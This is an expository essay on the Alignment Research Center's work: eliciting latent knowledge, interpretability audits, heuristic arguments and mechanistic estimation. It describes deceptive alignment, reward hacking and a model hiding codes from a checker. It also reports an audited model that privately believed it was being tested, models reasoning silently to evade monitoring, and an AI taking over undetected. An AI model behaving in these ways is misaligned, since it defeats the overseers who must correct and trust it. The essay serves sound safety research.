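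Other winners proposed training a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) noted that this resembles a common hope among machine learning researchers, that a model made honest while it is weak will stay honest through many small updates. ARC's counterexample was a predictor that starts to use a completely new way of predicting the world. The reporter would have to learn to translate it in one big step, and simulating a person might be easier. In practice, this objection is weaker than the others because it depends on how abruptly real models change.

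ARC was impressed by the number and quality of the entries, and some of the tricks and counterexamples were new to it. But most entrants explored approaches that ARC had already considered, and their ideas were more similar than it had expected. Perhaps there are few natural ideas, or perhaps the long document they had all just read shaped their thinking. When that document came out, Christiano gave a 50% chance that the worst-case problem was solvable and a 25% chance of major progress within a year, and nobody has solved it since.

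### Reading out what models know

Researchers now have tools that do something like the reporter's job on real language models, using activations, the numbers a network computes on its way to an answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. The training rewards accurate reconstruction. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers supported this finding with other methods.

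This is close to an idea that won prizes in ARC's contest, where several entrants proposed rewarding a reporter for answers that help a second AI, usually to guess the predictor's activations. ARC replied that the reporter could hide a code in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. The second AI would learn the code, and people would read plausible but made-up answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise point out that their training doesn't explicitly reward faithful explanations. The explanations still became more informative during training, which is decent evidence that ARC's counterexample doesn't usually happen.

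But training can also make a model worse at reading another model's activations. Activation Oracles are language models that answer questions about such activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) tested them on models that play a version of Taboo, giving hints about a secret word without saying it. Further training on these models' activations could make an oracle miss particular concepts, though one might have expected it to get better at reading them.

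Developers need such tools more as models do more of their thinking silently. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team at Anthropic used to focus mainly on fully understanding how networks work, but now puts more effort into research that could help with safety immediately or within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

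The tools are getting better. In preliminary work reported in *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improved a "lens" that turns activations into words, so that it more reliably picks up the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning.

Higher average accuracy would make these tools more valuable as one layer among several, but it wouldn't answer Christiano's worst-case question. To score a tool, researchers need cases where they know the truth. In the Taboo game, they know the secret word because they planted it, just as the vault's operator knows which trick they played on the camera. Such a test can expose a tool that only repeats what a casual observer would think, but not one that works out whatever a very thorough person could and fails only on things no person understands.

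Rare errors also matter more when an AI is searching for plans. Suppose a reporter wrongly approves one plan in 10,000. Someone trying plans at random would hardly ever notice. But an AI searching through a million plans would find about 100 that were wrongly approved, and it may well choose one of them, since a faked video can look better than any real outcome.

### Objections to worst-case reasoning

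Christiano originally called egregious misalignment "an extreme and somewhat strange failure mode" that developers should be able to avoid no matter what neural networks turn out to be like. In the comments on *My research methodology*, Yudkowsky objected that it is the default result of optimising for almost anything. He said Christiano's words would make a newcomer think that a developer had to add unusual code to cause it, when in fact nobody could yet write even a skeleton of code that would avoid it.

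Christiano reworded the sentence, but defended the thought behind it with an example from computer security. If opening a compressed file makes your computer record your keystrokes and send them to a stranger, that is a strange failure. It may be the default if programmers take no precautions, but good programming can rule it out. He also denied that people trying to build something useful should expect the result they would get from optimising for almost anything. Most of his optimism didn't depend on new theory. He thought it much more likely than Yudkowsky did that improvised methods would keep working until early AI systems had completely changed the situation.

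Another commenter compared AI to bridges. Most possible bridge designs would fall down, but you could make money betting that real bridges will stay up. Someone replied that this relies on somebody being able to sketch a bridge that would stand. This reply is the stronger part of Yudkowsky's objection. Christiano's method needs egregious misalignment to be avoidable, which it could be even if it is the default. But while programmers know how to write a safe program for opening files, nobody knows how to write the equivalent for a superhuman AI, so the security example can't give much confidence.

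Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, complained that the game steers researchers away from the most promising solutions. Abram Demski had recommended it in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, and Turner replied that players keep assuming speculative dangers until they are exploring "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space". In his example, a builder proposes rewarding an agent for approaching a diamond, and a breaker objects that the agent might learn to care about the reward process. Turner conjectured that a model which has first learned from ordinary data won't represent its own training in detail, so early rewards could attach to its concept of a diamond. He wanted researchers to find out when this is true, partly by experiment, before giving up on simple training.

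Demski answered that the builder is free to make this argument, and that the game also works with probabilities. Suppose a plan needs at least one of ten coins to land heads. The breaker can point out that all ten might land tails. The chance of that is about 1 in 1,000, which may be too high when human survival is at stake. With a billion coins, the builder can ignore the possibility. Turner granted that he had been criticising the game as he remembered people playing it. Demski agreed that the builder could run experiments, but doubted that we could learn much about far more capable models by observing today's.

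This defends a less strict game than ARC's. Christiano and colleagues reject a strategy if it fails in any possible case, "regardless of how likely that is", so Turner's conjecture about typical networks wouldn't help the builder even if it were true. ARC could reject a method that would have worked on every network anyone ever trains. That risk might be worth taking if the strict problem has a solution, because researchers could then ignore many messy facts about how networks learn. If there is no solution, they may have wasted years of work, as Shah feared.

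A related complaint is that the failure stories involve models unlike any real network. In the vault example, the predictor uses a Bayes net, a simple chart of variables and how they depend on one another. Christiano replied that some of the computation in real models will probably be similarly simple, and that he hadn't seen any alignment scheme that relies on a model being messy. He would start with simple models and move to complicated ones if a method worked on those.

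This answers the complaint about simplicity well, but it is a weaker defence of the assumption behind several of the counterexamples, that translating a model's knowledge could take more work than simulating a person. Language models learn from human writing and may mostly use human concepts, which could make translation easy. Christiano and colleagues accepted this possibility, but thought that models might become harder to understand as they surpass people. A high score on questions that people can check won't show whether a reporter is translating or simulating, since a good simulator would score well too. One of their ideas was to examine why a reporter's answers are consistent, because a translator and a simulator would be consistent for different reasons. To do that, ARC needed to define what counts as the reason for a network's behaviour.

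## Heuristic arguments and training on mechanistic estimates

In the vault example, the camera might keep showing a diamond because the diamond is still there, or because a thief has put a picture of it in front of the lens. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hoped to tell these cases apart through mechanistic anomaly detection, without training a reporter on human answers. Researchers would work out why the predictor's forecasts come true in training, then check whether the same explanation accounts for a new forecast. If the footage will look right for some other reason, something may be wrong. Mike Winer writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that this method would solve both deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only to get through training, and reward hacking, in which it cheats for a high score.

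All of this depends on what counts as an explanation. A proof would count, but nobody expects to prove much about a network with billions of weights. Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu studied a looser alternative, the heuristic argument, in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). A heuristic estimate starts from the assumption that quantities are unrelated and is revised when someone points out a connection.

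For example, suppose we want to estimate how often a number near one million and the number two above it are both prime. About 1 number in 14 is prime at that size, so if the two are unrelated, the answer is about 1 in 190. But a large prime is odd, so the number two above it is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime and raises the estimate to 1 in 95. Taking account of divisibility by 3 lowers it to 1 in 127, and similar corrections for 5, 7 and so on bring it to about 1 in 145. This estimate agrees well with counts of actual primes, although the reasoning isn't a proof.

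ARC now calls such a figure a mechanistic estimate when it is derived from the structure of a computation. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but the main rule is never to assume that behaviour you haven't seen resembles behaviour you have. Suppose a network has about a million possible inputs, and a rough argument suggests that its average output is 0. You try 100 inputs and get 1 every time. Extrapolating from that sample would give an average close to 1. A mechanistic estimate uses 1 for those 100 inputs and still uses 0 for the rest, which gives 0.0001. The estimate changes only when someone supplies a structural reason why the output is always 1.

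That seems perverse for most purposes. But a deceptive AI might behave well on every input anyone tries, and someone relying on those tests would then conclude that it was safe.

### Matching random sampling

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes how ARC wants to use the estimates. Developers build a detector that flags catastrophic outputs, search for inputs that make the model trigger it, and train the model to trigger it less. This requires knowing how often the model triggers the detector, and if catastrophes are very rare, measuring that by running random inputs will take far too long.

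ARC's "matching sampling principle" is the conjecture that a mechanistic estimate can always do at least as well as random sampling for the same amount of computation. More exactly, for every network architecture there is an estimator, and for every setting of the weights there is an explanation, roughly no longer than the weights themselves, such that

E[(G − μ)²] ≤ ε² · E[Var(M)]

Here G is the estimate, μ is the network's true average output, and Var(M) is the variance of the output across inputs. The estimator is allowed about as much time as it takes to run the network on 1/ε² inputs. The right-hand side is the expected squared error from averaging that many random samples. If a network outputs 0 and 1 equally often, its variance is ¼, so with time for 10,000 samples the estimate must typically be within about 0.005 of the truth.

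An explanation could meet the requirement trivially by containing the answer. To prevent this, ARC gives the network a second input, the "context", and asks for the average output in a randomly chosen context. The E in the inequality is an average over contexts. A short explanation can't list the answers for all of them, so it has to describe something about how the network works.

The explanation may be as incomprehensible to people as the network itself, since an algorithm will be reading it. Most interpretability research instead tries to give humans a partial understanding.

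To see why the principle might be true, suppose a circuit should output 1 half the time according to a simple argument, but really does so 49% of the time. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. ARC argues that if the gap is too large to be chance, it must have a structural cause that an explanation can describe, such as two parts of the circuit using the same input. Alternatively, only the first ten input bits might matter, and the circuit might happen to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation then specifies which bits matter, and the estimator uses its time to check the combinations. This can't do much better than sampling, so the principle only requires the estimator to match sampling.

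The gain could be enormous where there is more structure. In ARC's example, the detector flags an output only if three conditions all hold. Each holds one time in a million, and the explanation shows that they are independent, so the chance of all three is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by sampling would take roughly 10¹⁸ samples, but measuring the conditions separately takes about 3 million.

The estimate is this low only because it treats the three conditions as independent. If one cause triggered all three together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. Hidden connections like this are a particular concern in a deceptive model, so the method's safety depends on how good the search for them is.

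Under the principle, an explanation exists, but it is useful only if someone can find it. ARC therefore has a "train and explain" version, in which a second algorithm tracks training and builds the explanation as the network learns. This algorithm is allowed to take as long as training, up to a constant factor. If it takes exactly as long, the alignment tax is 100%, which ARC considers a small burden for avoiding catastrophe.

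This would fail Christiano's 2017 definition of competitive, because alignment would take half the total cost at every scale, and a less careful developer could put twice as much computing into training for the same money. Still, keeping the tax at 100% however capable the model becomes would be a remarkable achievement, and governments could more plausibly enforce a fixed tax than one that keeps growing. The "constant factor" is more worrying, because it could be ten, and Christiano once called a tenfold slowdown almost totally doomed. However, he says ARC is prepared to give up on any method that scales worse than training.

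### Random networks

ARC's best results so far are for untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which each layer of neurons feeds the next. They set the weights at random and estimated the average output over random inputs.

Suppose a neuron's input follows a standard bell curve, and the neuron outputs zero when the input is negative and otherwise passes it on. You can calculate its average output, 1/√(2π) or about 0.399, without running the neuron. Wu and colleagues do something similar for a whole network. They start from the known distribution of the inputs and calculate the average activation of each neuron in the first layer and how pairs of neurons vary together. For more accuracy, they also track how groups of three or four neurons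 depart from a bell curve. They use these summaries, which statisticians call cumulants, to calculate the next layer's cumulants, and so on until they reach the output.

They proved that, for a fixed number of layers, their best algorithm is faster than sampling by a factor of the network's width, ignoring constants, when the network is wide and the permitted error is small. The proof assumes that neurons apply polynomial functions, but the experiments used the more common kind of neuron just described. At width 256 with four hidden layers, the algorithms beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of compute, sometimes by a factor of over 100. With two hidden layers the factor was around 1,000, but with eight the most detailed versions did worse than sampling.

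These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In practice, the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that this is because ARC made no serious attempt to optimise them for real hardware. That looks fixable, but the algorithms' weakness on deep networks is more serious, since a large language model has dozens of layers.

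The results on rare events matter most for safety. Wu and colleagues made each output a yes-or-no event that was usually very unlikely, and compared their algorithm with a sampler limited to 5,695 samples. For an event that happens once in half a million runs, such a sampler would do better by guessing zero. The algorithm could estimate probabilities that low to within 30%.

An estimate like this can also replace the score used in training, an approach ARC calls mechanistic training. Ordinary training lowers the average loss, or penalty, on the examples it runs, while mechanistic training lowers the estimated average loss over all possible inputs. Suppose a disaster happens once in a million inputs and carries a penalty of 10 million. It adds 10 to the true average loss, but a training run of 100,000 examples has about a 90% chance of never including it, in which case the network would learn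 nothing about it. A good mechanistic estimate would include the disaster's effect on the average loss from the start.

So far Wu and colleagues have tried this only on a toy problem, training a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16. It worked well but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suspect it was less efficient because their estimates are reliable only for random weights, and the weights stop being random as soon as training begins.

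### Trained networks

ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, because every network starts out random. The inductive step would update the explanation each time training adjusts the weights. One idea is to describe the weights as a structured part, which training has selected, plus a random remainder that existing methods can handle.

Trained networks are very hard to understand even when tiny. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released a collection of them, described in *AlgZoo*. Some of these networks identify the second largest number in a list. ARC fully understood one with 10 parameters, which compares two numbers and gets about 1 case in 13,000 wrong. Its researchers calculated the error rate from the weights in a handful of steps, where sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs. They more or less understood a 32-parameter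 network for lists of three, and on that network their method did about as well as sampling.

The next network they studied closely has 432 parameters and handles lists of ten with 95.3% accuracy. They found neurons that track the largest number so far, and others that track the largest with one number left out. They used this idea to build a network by hand that is 99% accurate. But most of the trained network's other neurons were too entangled to analyse this way, and the researchers couldn't turn what they knew into a good estimate of its accuracy. ARC would consider matching sampling on this network a major breakthrough. Language models have billions of parameters, but ARC hopes to handle them with an automatic method rather than by studying neurons one at a time.

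*Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) extends ARC's methods to other random problems, such as counting the solutions to random logic puzzles. These problems also have no learned parameters, so the paper broadens the base case but does not address the inductive step.

### A contest and a counterexample

Even the base case is unfinished. In 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the contest platform AIcrowd ran the White-Box Estimation Challenge, which offered over $150,000 for better ways to estimate the outputs of random networks. Contestants could use any method, but ARC wrote in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that it strongly expected the best possible methods to avoid sampling entirely.

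In the first main phase, however, the best methods for networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep tended to be variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). For the second phase, which closed to submissions on 17 October, the organisers made the networks 1,024 wide and 16 deep to give methods like ARC's a better chance.

In *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, the contestant jamesrahenry (2026) surveyed the published entries with help from a language model. One team cut the error of an ARC-style method by 77%, but sampling with carefully chosen inputs still had only about one eighth of the remaining error. Other entries got good results by using a mechanistic estimate partway through the network to correct a sampled one. In jamesrahenry's own tests, ARC-style estimates did about as well as plain sampling on networks of the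 contest's size. The depth at which sampling overtook them rose from under 24 layers at width 64 to at least 48 layers at width 1,024.

So width helps, as ARC's theory predicts. The contest doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, since there may be a better mechanistic method that nobody has found. But it is some evidence against ARC's expectations, because many people with AI assistance mostly did better by sampling cleverly, even in this easy case with no training and no deception.

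ARC has also had a theoretical setback. It had conjectured that mechanistic estimates can always beat sampling by at least a small amount. Sampling's squared error after N samples is proportional to 1/N, so the sum of these errors over all N grows without limit, as 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … does. ARC hoped that the corresponding sum for a good mechanistic estimator would always be finite. On 4 December 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample, which they checked in the proof-checking language Lean. The counterexample disproves one version of the conjecture and makes the main version very likely false, although ARC found estimators with this advantage for several particular problems.

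Hilton and colleagues say this only slightly lowers their confidence in the matching sampling principle, which the counterexample doesn't contradict. That seems right, but it is still a loss, because ARC had hoped that "beats sampling", a precise property that AI systems could search for, could stand in for "mechanistic", which still has no formal definition. The work took about a person-year, and they now consider it a strategic mistake because they should have expected AI to be able to solve such a formal problem soon. They have since put more effort into conceptual work and preparing for more capable AI.

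### Obstacles

David Matolcsi, who has worked with ARC, published a critique of its agenda in 2025, covering the search for explanations, anomaly detection and estimating small probabilities. Winer replies that much of what ARC now considers central came later. The matching sampling principle did come later, but Winer acknowledges that several large problems remain.

Cryptographers generally believe that a program can be scrambled so that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs for each input. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, no analysis of the finished network could explain it. ARC proposes watching the training and recording each piece of structure as it appears. That is reasonable for a developer explaining its own model, but it wouldn't help an outside auditor who has only the final weights. ARC also doesn't yet know how to write such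 structure down. Winer says ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

Real-world data is another difficulty, because the principle assumes that inputs come from a known distribution, and nobody can deduce how often people will ask a chatbot for help with homework. ARC replies that it's fine to learn this by sampling, because training may have shaped the model to fool people, while nobody has shaped nature to do so. If you know that the inputs follow a bell curve but not where it is centred, you can estimate the centre from samples and then analyse the model mechanistically. ARC's argument is less convincing when the inputs come from attackers or other AI systems. ARC has spent very little time on the problem, though Winer thinks it has become a series of well-defined technical questions.

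Even a perfect estimator needs something to estimate, and Winer considers what to align AI to the most neglected part of the agenda. He would like an AI that helps people stay safe and learn, and leaves hard questions to their later judgement. But the AI must not manipulate those people into judging it favourably.

Christiano suggests using the estimator to calculate how likely it is that an incident would look horribly wrong if people investigated it. This probability should rise sharply when a model starts trying to take over, even though the estimator has no concept of "trying". But an AI might take over so cleverly that an investigation would find nothing. Christiano acknowledges this, and says that researchers would then need a way to refer to the causes of what people observe, not only to the observations. ARC has not solved this problem, which also arises in the stolen diamond example.

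Mechanistic anomaly detection was supposed to get around it. Winer says nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that he couldn't begin to explain how it would work. Many of his colleagues are still optimistic, but ARC has mostly set the idea aside while it tries to understand why models do well. That order makes sense, since you can't check whether an explanation still applies before you have one. It also means ARC could succeed at estimation and still be unable to detect the theft.

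### Christiano's odds

When Christiano returned to ARC in 2026, he said its plan rests on two bets. One is that everything a computer does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. If simulated billiard balls kept drifting to one side of the table, researchers would be surprised, but people have eventually explained almost every surprise of this kind. He thinks neural networks are more complicated than these examples but not different in kind.

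The other bet is that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it. Mathematicians have found and explained thousands of patterns by hand. Training now finds far more complicated patterns automatically, so perhaps a similar process could find the explanations. Christiano gives this less than even odds. The history he appeals to doesn't settle how much harder explaining is than finding, because people often notice a pattern long before anyone can explain it.

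Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals are to find explanations automatically and efficiently for models trained on real-world data, and to use them to answer questions that can't be answered by sampling. He believes success would greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover. After allowing for the chance of failure and for how much difference ARC's own work makes, he expects it to reduce the risk by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. He also thinks that if the plan is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.
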